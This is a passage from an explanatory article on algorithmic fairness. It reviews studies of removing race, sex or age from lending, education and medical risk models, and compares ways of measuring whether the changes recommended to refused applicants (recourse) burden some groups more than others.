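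A lender that only wants to stop other inputs from standing in for age has a simpler option. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that eliminates proxy effects and loses less accuracy than banning inputs such as postcodes and credit scores. In the linear case, the lender can fit the model with age included, so that credit history gets only its own weight, $\beta$, and then score every applicant as if they were the same age.

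For the invented lender, $\beta$ is 0, so credit history would drop out again. If the lender scored everyone as a 40-year-old under the first rule, A and the 50-year-old with A's finances would both score −1 and need $5,000 more income. C would score −2 and need $10,000 more. The lender would lose all the information that age provides, including the part it had recovered through credit history, so it might again want a stricter threshold. It would also have to collect its borrowers' ages and use them to fit the model, which some people who want age removed are trying to prevent.

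## What have studies found when demographic inputs were removed?

The effect of removing a demographic input from a model depends on how much the input adds to the prediction and how well the other inputs predict that attribute. Researchers can measure the effect by fitting a model twice to the same records, once with the input and once without. They have mostly done this with race and sex, and they usually find that overall accuracy barely changes. However, results for one group can change a lot even when overall accuracy changes little.

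### Predicting who will drop out of college

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) built a model to predict which students at a large public university in the United States would not return a year after enrolling, so that staff could offer help early. Their records covered 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in online degrees. One version of the model used first-term grades, courses, earlier school results, age and four protected attributes: gender, membership of an underrepresented minority, being a first-generation college student, and high financial need. The other version left out those four attributes. They fitted both versions to earlier intakes and tested them on students who started in autumn 2018.

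For online students, leaving out the four attributes lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 75.6%, and the share of actual dropouts that the model identified from 67.3% to 67.1%. For on-campus students, neither figure changed. None of the differences was statistically significant. Yu and colleagues also compared accuracy and error rates between groups, such as men and women. For on-campus students, the model worked better for some groups than for others, but the gaps were about the same size whether or not it used the four attributes.

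The model lost little when the four attributes were removed, mainly because they had little to do with dropping out. On a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction, the attributes scored only 0.006 when used on their own. The researchers also tested whether the remaining inputs already revealed the attributes. This was partly true of gender, which those inputs predicted with a score of 0.16 to 0.19, but not of the other three. Removing the attributes might have a larger effect at a university where background mattered more.

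Adding the attributes did change where individual students ranked on the list of predicted risk. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those with low financial need moved up by about 105 places on average, and those with high need moved down by 60. Removing the attributes has the opposite effect. Yu and colleagues describe adding them as slightly fairer, because it tends to lower the predicted risk of groups that drop out more often. That is debatable, since the university wants to use the list to offer help, and a student with high financial need who moves down it may be less likely to get any.

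These shifts hardly affected which students the model flagged. The researchers set each version's threshold to flag the same share of students as had dropped out in earlier years, so removing the demographic inputs could change which students were flagged but not how many.

### Almost the same accuracy, but different loans

In lending, an equally small change in accuracy had larger consequences. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from an American online platform whose model excludes race and gender. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained new models on the same inputs. One version left out race and gender, and the other used estimates of them based largely on borrowers' names.

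Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.667 with race and gender as inputs and 0.665 without them.

They also checked whether each version was calibrated, meaning that about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% default. The version without race and gender slightly overestimated women's risk and clearly underestimated black borrowers' risk. The platform's results suggest that its model has the same problem. Its loans returned 9.1% a year for women and 8.3% for men. Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women were paying more than men, and black borrowers were paying less than the other three groups.

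Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for the gaps. A lender that dislikes risk will want a higher return from riskier borrowers, but black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so risk aversion should have made their loans more profitable. The gaps also didn't seem to come from some groups being better at shopping around, since the gaps remained when the researchers simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer.

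Adding race and gender to the model would correct the predictions, with these estimated effects:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

Excluding race and gender therefore helps black borrowers on this platform and hurts women. Whether that is fair depends on what one wants to equalise. People who want borrowers with the same risk to pay the same price should object to the current model, but those who care more about black borrowers' access to credit might defend it, particularly since the extra risk may reflect disadvantage. Coots and colleagues suggest that people with the same income may have different access to family or friends who can help them through a bad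 month.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, also found that women are worse off when a lender can't use gender. They simulated lending decisions with data from Home Credit, an international lender. Removing gender cut profits by only about 0.25% but increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times, according to Ovchinnikov's account in INSEAD Knowledge, *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*.

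In one example, a woman with three years of work experience is as likely to repay as a man with five. A model that isn't given gender must treat everyone with three years of experience alike. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, Kelley explains that women were the better borrowers in this setting but also the minority, so the model's estimate for people with three years of experience mostly reflects how men behave, and the model refuses the woman along with the men.

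Kelley and colleagues' figure of 2.8 is based on comparing the share of approved men who repaid with the share of approved women who repaid. If approved women repay more often, the lender may be holding women to a stricter standard. But the shares can also differ when a lender judges every applicant's risk perfectly and applies one cut-off to all of them, because one group may contain more very safe borrowers. Coots and colleagues compared profits instead of default rates for this reason. The 2.8 is also a multiple, so we can't tell from it how large the gap was to begin with.

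Removing gender from the Home Credit data made a difference even though the other inputs could predict an applicant's gender with up to 91% accuracy. Kelley and colleagues attribute this to the way developers build complex models. Without gender, the training process creates and selects different inputs, and the finished model may not make full use of the information about gender in those inputs. Lipton and colleagues proved that a model can reconstruct a missing attribute, but their proof does not establish that ordinary training will produce such a model.

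### Cancer risk

The largest effects on a single group come from medicine. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, removed race and ethnicity from a model that doctors use to decide how often to screen women and whether to offer extra scans. Their data covered 931,186 women aged 40 to 74. The AUC fell from 0.682 to 0.677, but these were the results for women who have a mammogram every year:

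| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black women rated intermediate or high risk | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Asian women rated intermediate or high risk | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Black women with advanced cancer who had been rated intermediate or high risk | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women with advanced cancer who had been rated intermediate or high risk | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Without race, the model predicted 39% too few advanced cancers among black women and 28% too many among Asian women.

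The overall AUC didn't reflect this for two reasons. First, removing race lowers the predictions for nearly all black women together, so it hardly affects how the model ranks them against each other. The AUC within this group rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.656. Second, black women had only about 9% of the mammograms, so errors about them have little effect on the overall AUC.

Kerlikowske and colleagues also reset the cut-offs after removing race. For example, they defined "high risk" as the top 5% of each version's predictions instead of keeping the old cut-off. The share of all women rated intermediate or high risk therefore fell only from 19.6% to 18.3%, and removing race mostly redistributed those ratings between groups.

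Rating more black women as high-risk has a drawback, because most of them will never develop advanced cancer and some will have false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. The model with race predicted the number of cancers in every group almost exactly, but a regression with a separate term for each group will usually do that on the data used to fit it, so the match might be less exact for new patients. Even so, the model without race seems less fair, because it misses more than half of the advanced cancers among black women.

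### When the same answer means different things

Removing race can also cause errors when the quality of the records differs by race. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of whom were black. A family history of the disease normally indicates a higher risk. But only 5.9% of black participants reported one, compared with 8.4% of white participants, even though black participants got the disease slightly more often. Black participants were also more likely not to know their family history.

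The researchers found that a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants and made no difference for black participants. A "no" from a black participant was less reassuring because it more often meant that nobody had asked or that the participant didn't know.

A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. Here that weight raised the odds by 26%, too little for white participants and too much for black participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight differ by race, the increase was 80% for white participants and 2% for black participants. The model also gave black participants higher odds when they reported no family history.

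In the shift in weights described earlier, an omitted attribute raised or lowered the score by a fixed amount. Here the attribute also changes how much another input should count, so adding a fixed number of points for race wouldn't completely correct the error.

Adjusting for race raised the AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613. But if a clinic screened the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 74.4% of those screened would be black with the race-adjusted model, compared with 66.1% with the unadjusted model. Since the clinic would screen the same number of people either way, some places would shift from white to black participants.

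### Most decisions stay the same

These examples could give the impression that removing race changes most people's care. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, tested this for three diseases by comparing the decisions that doctors would make as well as the predicted risks. The predictions changed considerably for many patients, but few patients crossed the threshold for treatment or screening:

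| Disease | Decision | Patients with the same decision either way | Benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Statins at 7.5% risk | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs at 1.67% risk | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT scan at 2% risk | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The benefits are in units where 1 is the value of intervening for somebody who has the disease, before subtracting the cost. Write $c$ for the cost of intervening, including side effects and time off work, and $r$ for the patient's risk. The expected benefit of intervening is

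$$r(1 - c) + (1 - r)(-c) = r - c$$

A doctor should therefore intervene when $r$ is greater than the threshold $c$, which is 0.075 for statins. Suppose a patient's true risk is 8% but a model without race puts it at 7%, so the patient doesn't get the drug. The expected loss is only 0.08 − 0.075 = 0.005 units. Some patients lose more, but their true risk is further from the threshold, so a wrong prediction is less likely to put them on the other side of it.

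An earlier paper, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern. Using race made the predictions substantially more accurate, but the clinical gains were modest. This weakens the example of Asian patients whom doctors screen too late, though it doesn't remove the problem for those patients.

One breast cancer study found that 97% of decisions stayed the same, while Kerlikowske and colleagues found a large change for black women. The two studies used different models and looked at different decisions, so their results needn't match. But a figure for the whole population can also hide a large change in a small group. The share of black women rated intermediate or high risk fell by about 34 percentage points, and they had about 9% of the mammograms. That is only about 3% of all the women, so nearly everyone's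 rating could still have stayed the same.

The calculation by Coots and colleagues also assumes that the predictions with race are correct. To estimate predictions without race, they averaged each patient's predictions across racial groups, weighting each group by how common it was among people with the same other risk factors, rather than refitting the models. They warn that a model built without race from the start might have smaller errors, especially if developers add new inputs that carry some of the same information as race.

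Leaving out race loses more benefit when treatment is scarce. If there isn't enough treatment for everybody who would benefit, a health service has to set a higher threshold, and people just below it miss treatment that would have helped them. In the study's example, only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, about a quarter of the total, can get statins. Using race then adds about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 black patients to the roughly 533 gained without it.

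Loans are more like this second case. The threshold for statins balances benefits and drawbacks for the same patient, so a patient near it has little to lose either way. A lender's threshold is where the *lender* is indifferent, but an applicant who just misses it may badly need the money. That only people near the threshold are affected is therefore much less comforting in lending than in medicine.

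### Which kind of fairness?

Even with the same patients and the same two models, researchers can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different measures. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. They predicted whether the cancer would return within three years. The overall AUC was 0.75 with or without race. For each of several measures, they then subtracted the worst-performing group's result from the best-performing group's:

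| Measure | Gap without race | Gap with race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| Recurrences that the model missed | 8.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Patients without a recurrence whom the model flagged | 5.6 points | 17.8 points |
| Flagged patients who had a recurrence | 7.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Unflagged patients who had no recurrence | 5.1 points | 4.8 points |

When the model includes race, four of the five gaps are smaller, but the gap in false alarms more than triples. Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer in several respects. They also point out that missing a recurrence does much more harm than an unnecessary test, which is a good reason to give false alarms less weight. Where false alarms cause most of the harm, as in crime prediction, the same results would be an argument for leaving race out.

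A smaller gap between groups isn't always an improvement, either. The model without race was best at ranking black patients, with an AUC of 0.79. Adding race lowered this to 0.76 and lowered the AUC for both Hispanic and Asian patients from 0.72 to 0.71. The gap narrowed because the best result got worse, which benefited nobody. But adding race also made the predicted risks for black patients match their actual risks much more closely.

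These results also depend on the threshold, which Khor and colleagues set at 5% for both models. Including race raised the predicted risks of many minority patients, so more of them exceeded it. Among Asian patients, the model with race missed 1.6% of recurrences, compared with 10% for the model without it, but flagged 81.9% of those who had no recurrence, compared with 64.4%. The reduction in missed recurrences is less certain than the percentages suggest, because only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence and the model missed roughly one of them instead of six.

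Khor and colleagues combined recurrences caught and unnecessary tests into a single measure of benefit. By that measure, leaving race out was slightly better overall and better for white and black patients, but including it was better for Hispanic and Asian patients.

### When leaving demographics out improves the model

By contrast, *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) found that removing race from neural networks that predict how the disease will progress made nearly all of them both more accurate and fairer. Removing education also improved fairness between education groups for most networks, though it did less for fairness by sex and race. The paper concludes that developers can generally leave out race, education and sex.

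Extra information can make predictions worse when a model doesn't use it perfectly. A flexible model can overfit, which means fitting accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold more generally. If the data contain few people from one group, a handful of unusual patients can distort the model's predictions for the whole group. Zink and colleagues mention overfitting as one reason why adjusting for race may not improve predictions. It is also one possible explanation for the Alzheimer's result.

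In the Home Credit study, however, removing gender from complex models increased discrimination. The type of model alone therefore isn't enough for a developer to predict the result.

Keeping demographic inputs also does not ensure that a model's errors are evenly spread across groups. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, built models to predict how long American outpatients would stay in treatment with medication for opioid addiction. Race and age were influential inputs, but the models still overestimated how likely black patients were to quit early and how likely older patients were to stay for more than 180 days. A clinic that used the 180-day prediction to decide whom to follow up might overlook older patients who were about to leave. Attempts to fix such errors often caused more errors for other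 groups or made the predictions less accurate overall.

### What if the records are wrong?

These comparisons all measure a model against recorded outcomes. As with arrest records, a model that includes race can score better by predicting a bias in the data. In medicine, this could happen if doctors tested one group of patients less often and missed more of their cancers. Zink and colleagues list this as one reason adjusting for race may fail, but found that their own result held when they defined the cancer outcome in other ways.

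This problem probably affects some studies less than others. A university knows whether a student has re-enrolled, and a lender knows whether a borrower has missed a payment. But the American platform's repayment records can't show how its rejected applicants would have behaved.

The older equation for estimating how fast the kidneys filter blood included race. American medicine has largely replaced it with one that doesn't, partly because of concern that the old equation gave black patients lower priority for transplants, according to Coots and colleagues. But Khor and colleagues cite research in which leaving out race led to kidney function being underestimated more in black patients than in white patients.

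Both concerns can be valid. A low estimate suggests that the kidneys are failing, so an underestimate could get a patient onto the transplant list sooner but could also lead their doctor to reduce a drug dose unnecessarily. Whether the race-free equation is better for black patients therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

The American Heart Association has also published PREVENT, a set of equations that predict cardiovascular disease without using race. The errors that Coots and colleagues found after averaging race out of an older equation don't necessarily apply to PREVENT, because its developers built new equations instead of removing race from an existing one.

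### What this means for age and advice

The evidence on race and sex doesn't transfer easily to age. Yu and colleagues kept age in both versions of their dropout model, although their online students averaged 27 years old and their on-campus students about 20. Zink and colleagues also kept age in both versions of their cancer model. A lender that wants to know the effect of removing age would need to test the change on its own borrowers.

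These studies compared predictions, errors, approvals, interest rates and medical benefits, but none measured advice, which would require calculating what a refused applicant would have to change under each version of the model.

Their results on decisions can't fill this gap, because advice depends on how far a person is from the threshold. If removing an input changes almost everyone's score but moves only 2% of people across the threshold, few decisions change, but the advice to nearly everyone the model refuses could change. The invented lender refuses applicant A with or without age in the model, so a count of changed decisions wouldn't include A, even though the raise A needs is different.

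## Why can advice that never mentions a group still cost that group more?

A lender can remove age from its model, or hold it fixed, and advise refused applicants only about income, debts and employment. Young people may still have to do far more than older ones to follow that advice. To find out, an auditor has to compare what refused people in each group would have to do.

*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that advises a refused applicant from a privileged group to earn $500 more a month, and one from an underprivileged group to stay in steady work for 24 more months. Neither piece of advice mentions a group. Someone in a secure job could complete the 24 months just by waiting, but a person who depends on short contracts may be unable to.

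### Starting points, options and effort

For a linear classifier, we can write the cost of getting approved by changing a single input $j$ as

$$\text{cost} = e_j \times \frac{s}{|w_j|}$$

Here $s$ is the number of points the person is short, $w_j$ is the weight on the input, and $e_j$ is the effort each unit of change takes. The weights are the same for everyone, but members of one group may be short by more points, have to change different inputs, or need more effort to make the same change.

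Under the invented lender's rule that leaves out age, applicant A needs a $15,000 raise. Someone with the same income and debt but 15 years of credit history, instead of A's five, needs a raise of only $5,000. Hardly any 25-year-old has 15 years of credit history, so young applicants tend to start further from the threshold.

People who are equally far from the threshold can still have different options. If applicant B also has five years of history, B is 2 points short. An applicant with the same history who earns $45,000 and owes $10,000 is also 2 points short, but could reach the threshold by paying off about $6,700 of debt instead of getting a raise. B has no debt, so B can reach it only by earning $10,000 more or waiting ten years.

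The same advice can be harder for one group to follow than for another. Barrainkua and colleagues imagine a system that tells all rejected students to retake a standardised test. Retaking it is a minor nuisance for students who can afford tutoring and several attempts, but a serious obstacle for those who can't. An auditor who compared only the wording of the advice would miss this difference.

Budde and colleagues found that auditors can miss such disparities when they assume that everyone can change the same inputs. Once the researchers let the feasible changes vary from person to person, they found gaps between socio-demographic groups in the cost and plausibility of the advice. They quote Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's concern that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often and have the least time, money and energy to pursue it.

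### Men and women with the same predicted risk

Ustun and colleagues tested whether the cost of recourse differs between men and women when a model doesn't use gender. They trained a logistic regression without gender on the 1,000 people in German Credit, then compared refused men and women who had similar predicted risk and the same actual outcome (both good customers or both bad). The cost of recourse still differed between the sexes.

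A logistic regression calculates each person's risk directly from their score, so people matched by predicted risk are the same number of points short. Since their starting points can't explain much of the difference, it must come mainly from which inputs they could change and how many percentiles each change moved them.

Ustun and colleagues list the options for one matched pair, both of them good customers. The woman had asked for 7,432 marks and the man for 15,857, each over 36 months. Both could have qualified by registering a telephone and taking a smaller, shorter loan. She would have had to cut the loan by 88% and repay it in 7 months, while he would have had to cut it by 77% and repay it in 21. Each could also have qualified by borrowing about half what they had asked for, with a guarantor and more money in the bank, but he would also have had to find a job.

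One pair isn't enough to establish which sex was worse off overall. Ustun and colleagues chart the distributions of cost but don't quantify the gap, so the experiment is better evidence that costs can differ even when gender is omitted than of how much they differ.

### When the data mostly describe other people

Their other experiment, on age, does give a number. Young adults in the United States often lack the credit history to get a loan, so they are scarce in the records that lenders use to train models. Ustun and colleagues simulated an extreme case with the Give Me Some Credit dataset by training one model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. Both models used age, but the search for advice held it fixed.

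For young adults, the median of the largest shift required in any single input rose from 14 percentile points with the full data to 66 without the under-35s. A 66-point shift is, for example, a move from the 20th percentile to the 86th. The difference was smaller in other age groups. For one 28-year-old, the number of options fell from four to one.

Ustun and colleagues set both models to approve the same 10% of people, so a stricter threshold can't explain the increase. Costs rose both for young people who later got into financial difficulty and for those who didn't.

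The size of the effect is less reliable. Few lenders will have no borrowers under 35, and a lender that approves more than 10% of applicants might see a smaller change. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) also criticises Give Me Some Credit as a poorly documented dataset of unclear origin. But a lender whose records contain few young people has good reason to check what changes young applicants would need to make for its model to approve them.

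Ganesh and colleagues identify another way in which the majority's data can make advice harder for everyone else to follow. Some methods, such as *ElliCE*, recommend changes that should still be sufficient after the lender updates its model. To do this, they have to move people towards the kinds of records most common among successful applicants, which tend to reflect the majority. In tests on 39 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that this requirement made disparities between groups worse. A person from a smaller group may have to choose between easier changes that could stop being sufficient after an update and more reliable changes that would make their record more like the majority's.

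### Equal average cost

An auditor who wants to compare groups needs a measure, and the obvious one is the average cost. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, define a refused person's cost as the distance to the nearest point that the model would approve:

$$r(x) = \min_{x':\, h(x') = 1} d(x, x')$$

They average this over the refused members of each group and treat the model as fair if the two averages are nearly equal. As motivation, they imagine a lender that advises a business owner to double their net worth but advises someone from another group to take a cheap course in money management. They worry that a system could offer a group "token recourse" while covertly discriminating against it.

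Gupta and colleagues anticipate the objection that equalising the effort required of different groups lowers the standard for disadvantaged people. They reply that this objection assumes the original standard was right.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately leave the action set out of their definition because they want to compare groups rather than advise individuals, so their measure does not capture differences in people's options. For a linear classifier, the distance is a person's shortfall in points divided by a constant, so everyone with the same score is equally far from approval. By this measure, the matched man and woman in German Credit are nearly the same distance from approval, whatever each of them can change. If the model uses age, the smallest change that leads to approval may also include getting older.

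### How equal averages can hide unequal refusals

Averaging only over refused people causes a different problem, because the average doesn't depend on how many of them there are. Suppose that a lender gets 1,000 applications from people under 35 and 1,000 from older people, and that 600 in each group would repay:

| | Under 35 | 35 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 500 | 100 |
| Average raise needed by refused applicants | $10,000 | $10,000 |
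| **Average over all applicants** | **$5,000** | **$1,000** |
| Refused although they would have repaid | 200 | 30 |
| Average raise needed by these applicants | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| **Social burden** | **$2,000** | **$300** |

A young applicant is five times as likely as an older one to need a raise to be approved, but this lender is still perfectly fair by Gupta and colleagues' measure, because refused applicants in both groups need an average raise of $10,000.

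Barrainkua and colleagues propose two measures that take refusals into account, shown in bold. One multiplies the average cost among a group's refused members by the group's rejection rate:

$$C = \text{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{refused}] \times P(\text{refused})$$

This equals the average cost over the whole group if people whom the model approves count as zero. The other measure, social burden, includes only qualified people, here those who would repay. It multiplies their average cost by the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the model wrongly refuses:

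$$B = \text{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{refused, qualified}] \times P(\text{refused} \mid \text{qualified})$$

Qualified people are singled out because the effort required of them results from the model's mistakes. The 200 young people in the table who would have repaid have to earn more to make up for the lender's error.

Barrainkua and colleagues found the same problem when they reanalysed a classifier trained on synthetic data with Gupta and colleagues' method, which aims to equalise average costs between groups. The groups' average costs were similar among refused people, but one group's cost was clearly higher once its higher rejection rate was included.

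Multiplying the rejection rate by the average cost can also hide differences between groups. A group in which half the people need a $2,000 raise gets the same product as one in which a tenth need a $10,000 raise, though being refused is much worse in the second group. An auditor should therefore report the rejection rate and the average cost as well as their product. Social burden is also hard to calculate in lending, because a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

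Comparing groups can also mislead because two groups may be equally badly off. In one experiment by Barrainkua and colleagues, a standard correction made the false negative rate the same for men and women, but the model then approved almost nobody. The social burden on the worse-off sex rose from about 5 to about 24 units of distance, although the second figure varied enormously between runs. The researchers recommend reporting the burden on the worst-off group as well as the gap between groups.

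### The same person in another group

One group can also need larger changes than another to get approved, even when both have the same rejection rate and the model makes no mistakes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example in which a bank approves a credit card for anyone with an above-average income. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in the second are twice as spread out. For illustration, suppose the average is $40,000 and incomes are normally distributed, with standard deviations of $10,000 and $20,000. The bank refuses half of each group, but the people it refuses need an average raise of about $8,000 in the first group and $16,000 in the second.

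If income above the average is exactly what makes someone qualified, the bank refuses nobody who is qualified, and the social burden is zero for both groups. Whether the bank treats the two groups unfairly then depends on whether unqualified people are entitled to an equally short route to approval. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think they are, because people in one group have to work harder than similar people in the other to reach the same goal.

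Group averages can also hide unfairness to individuals. Suppose an employer hires people from one group only if they have a certain trait, and people from another group only if they lack it. If half of each group has the trait, the rejection rates and average distances are equal. Yet every rejected person would have been hired if they had belonged to the other group.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore propose that each person's cost should be the same as if they had belonged to another group. They measure unfairness as the largest difference for anyone in the data:

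$$\max_{a,\,v} \left|\, r(v) - r(v_a(u)) \,\right|$$

Here $v$ is the person's actual data and $v_a(u)$ is the data of their "twin" in group $a$. The auditor calculates the twin's data from a causal model, as with the effects of a raise, but changes the person's group and keeps the leftover term $u$ the same. The costs $r$ also account for knock-on effects.

They tried this on Adult, a US census dataset in which models predict who has a high income. Their model didn't use age, sex or nationality. They took 80 people with negative predictions and gave each of them seven twins, covering the other combinations of the three attributes, with age split at 38. The largest difference was for a woman aged 38 or over from outside the United States, who worked 25 hours a week without pay:

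| Version of the person | Easiest change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-US woman, 38 or over (actual) | Work 92 hours a week | 67.0 |
| US woman, 38 or over | Get a professional degree | 6.4 |
| US woman, under 38 | Work 92 hours a week | 64.7 |
| US man, 38 or over | Get a professional degree | 5.5 |

Age wasn't an input, but for the US version of this woman, being under 38 raised the cost tenfold.

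### Is 92 hours a week harder than a degree?

However, these costs are not believable measures of effort. The woman's cost of 67 is the difference between the recommended 92 hours of work a week and her current 25. The dataset numbers the levels of education, and the costs of around 6 for a professional degree match the number of levels the person would have to climb. The scale treats one more hour of work a week as equal to one more level of education, so a professional degree looks ten times easier than the longer hours. A scale that gave more weight to education could shrink the gap or change who seems worst off. Nobody should recommend a 92-hour week anyway, since it means working more than 13 hours a day, every day.

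The choice of measure also affected which groups seemed furthest apart. The largest gap was between older US men and older non-US women when von Kügelgen and colleagues used plain distance, and between older US women and older non-US women when they included causal effects.

Percentiles avoid mixing hours with degrees, but they don't measure effort either. Moving from the 45th to the 52nd percentile of income has the same calculated cost for a graduate with several job offers as for a carer who can only work mornings. Any formula that gives the same change the same cost for everyone will miss cases like the retaken test, where the effort differs only because of who has to make the change.

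### Does "had you been of another race" make sense?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise a more basic objection to comparing people with twins in another group. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, they argue that the comparison may be incoherent for race and similar categories. In their example, an algorithm denies admission to Nora, who is Latina. Deciding whether it would have admitted her if she weren't Latina requires imagining her with a different race and nearly everything else unchanged.

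Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the main theories of race don't allow us to change Nora's race while leaving the rest of her life the same. Some philosophers deny that races exist, in which case there is nothing to change. Others think that history and power relations created racial categories, so being Latina isn't a separate fact about Nora that we could change on its own. The change would make most sense if race were a biological trait, a view Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated.

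They also doubt that there is a neutral way to choose what stays the same. The verdict on the algorithm can depend on whether we assume the other Nora would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same school, and a causal model only contains the assumptions of whoever drew it up.

Kusner and others, who introduced counterfactual fairness, had already argued that race can be treated as a cause because researchers can experiment with how people *perceive* someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that people don't agree on what they are perceiving either.

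The objection is a serious problem for von Kügelgen and colleagues' measure, which needs a whole alternative history for each person. It is less serious for the direct test for bias, which changes only the entry for race in Nora's record. If the output changes, the model uses race, whatever race is. It would be a mistake to present this as a finding about what Nora's life would have been like had her race been different.

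Age is less puzzling than race, since A will be 50 one day. But "if A had been 50" could mean A after another 25 years of work, or someone born 25 years earlier who started work in a different economy. An auditor has to say which one they mean.

### Asking what else could have been different

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, hold protected attributes fixed and ask what other circumstances would explain a different outcome for the same person. They use a *backtracking counterfactual*, which keeps every equation in the causal model unchanged and varies the background conditions that feed into it.

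Suppose an employer hires anyone who belongs to the majority or has the right qualifications. Only minority candidates would then need the qualifications to get the job. Bynum and colleagues would say that majority and minority candidates have different opportunities. They measure the effort required as the difference between a person's actual circumstances and those that would go with the other outcome. None of this requires imagining the minority candidate as a member of the majority.

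One test of the idea used simulated job applicants, with age group as the protected attribute. When qualifications didn't depend on age, every model that used only changeable inputs gave individuals equal opportunities. When age-related circumstances affected one of the qualifications, no model gave individuals equal opportunities, and even random decisions didn't.

The lottery failed even though it favours nobody, because the test also compares the qualifications that people are likely to have, and no hiring rule can change those. An employer whose model fails therefore can't tell from the result alone whether the model is at fault. Bynum and colleagues conclude that when unequal qualifications cause the failure, the remedy is to change whatever made them unequal. An auditor who considers the imbalance in a qualification morally acceptable can leave that qualification out of the comparison,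 and some models will then pass. The method doesn't require imagining a person in another group, but it still needs a causal model, and the verdict can depend on a moral judgement that the auditor makes beforehand.

### Looking inside the groups

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, consider comparisons with twins impractical because they require strong causal assumptions. They prefer to compare real people in small subgroups, such as men and women who are married and work full-time in clerical jobs.

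They also show that average cost can make the wrong group look worse off. In their example, a company's model rejects five employees of each of two races for promotion. The average cost of recourse is 2.0 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, but the second average is higher only because one person has a cost of 6. The other four could succeed at a cost of 2 or less. If the company considers any cost above 2 unrealistic, 80% of the rejected employees of the second race have recourse, compared with 60% of those of the first.

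An auditor also has to decide how to count people who have no recourse. Kavouras and colleagues allow the average to exclude them, but this can make a group look better off because its worst-placed members have no options and are therefore not counted. Any such average should appear alongside the share of people who have recourse.

Some of their measures don't need a cost formula. One compares the share of each group that could succeed through any of the listed changes. Another counts how many changes would work for at least, say, 70% of the group. With these measures, no one has to decide whether getting a degree is harder than working longer hours, though someone still has to choose which changes to list.

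Kavouras and colleagues applied them to a model trained on Adult. Among people aged 41 to 50 who worked in sales, moving to an executive or managerial job would have reversed the prediction for about 40% of the men. No listed change would have reversed it for even 30% of the women. Some of the changes listed for these women included being over 50, so the audit didn't hold age fixed.

Another of their findings shows that a subgroup's unfairness ranking can depend heavily on the measure. Among white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and didn't live with family, getting married would have reversed the prediction for 70.5% of the women. No change would have reversed it for enough of the men to reach the 70% cut-off, so one measure gave the subgroup an infinite score for unfairness against men and ranked it the most unfair. But the difference between the sexes was only 11 percentage points,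 and a measure that compared the percentages directly ranked the same subgroup 2,950th. The finding also depends on treating marriage as something a system could recommend.

Audits of recourse can also be misled, since the way an auditor divides people into subgroups can mask bias, as Kavouras and colleagues warn.

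## What does the law require when age or another protected attribute affects a decision?

A US lender that refuses applicant A partly for being 25 may have to give age as a reason. Useful advice leaves age out because A can't change it, so the refusal letter may have to include a reason that doesn't help A get approved. European law creates a similar tension, though its duties are less specific.

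### When can a US lender count age?

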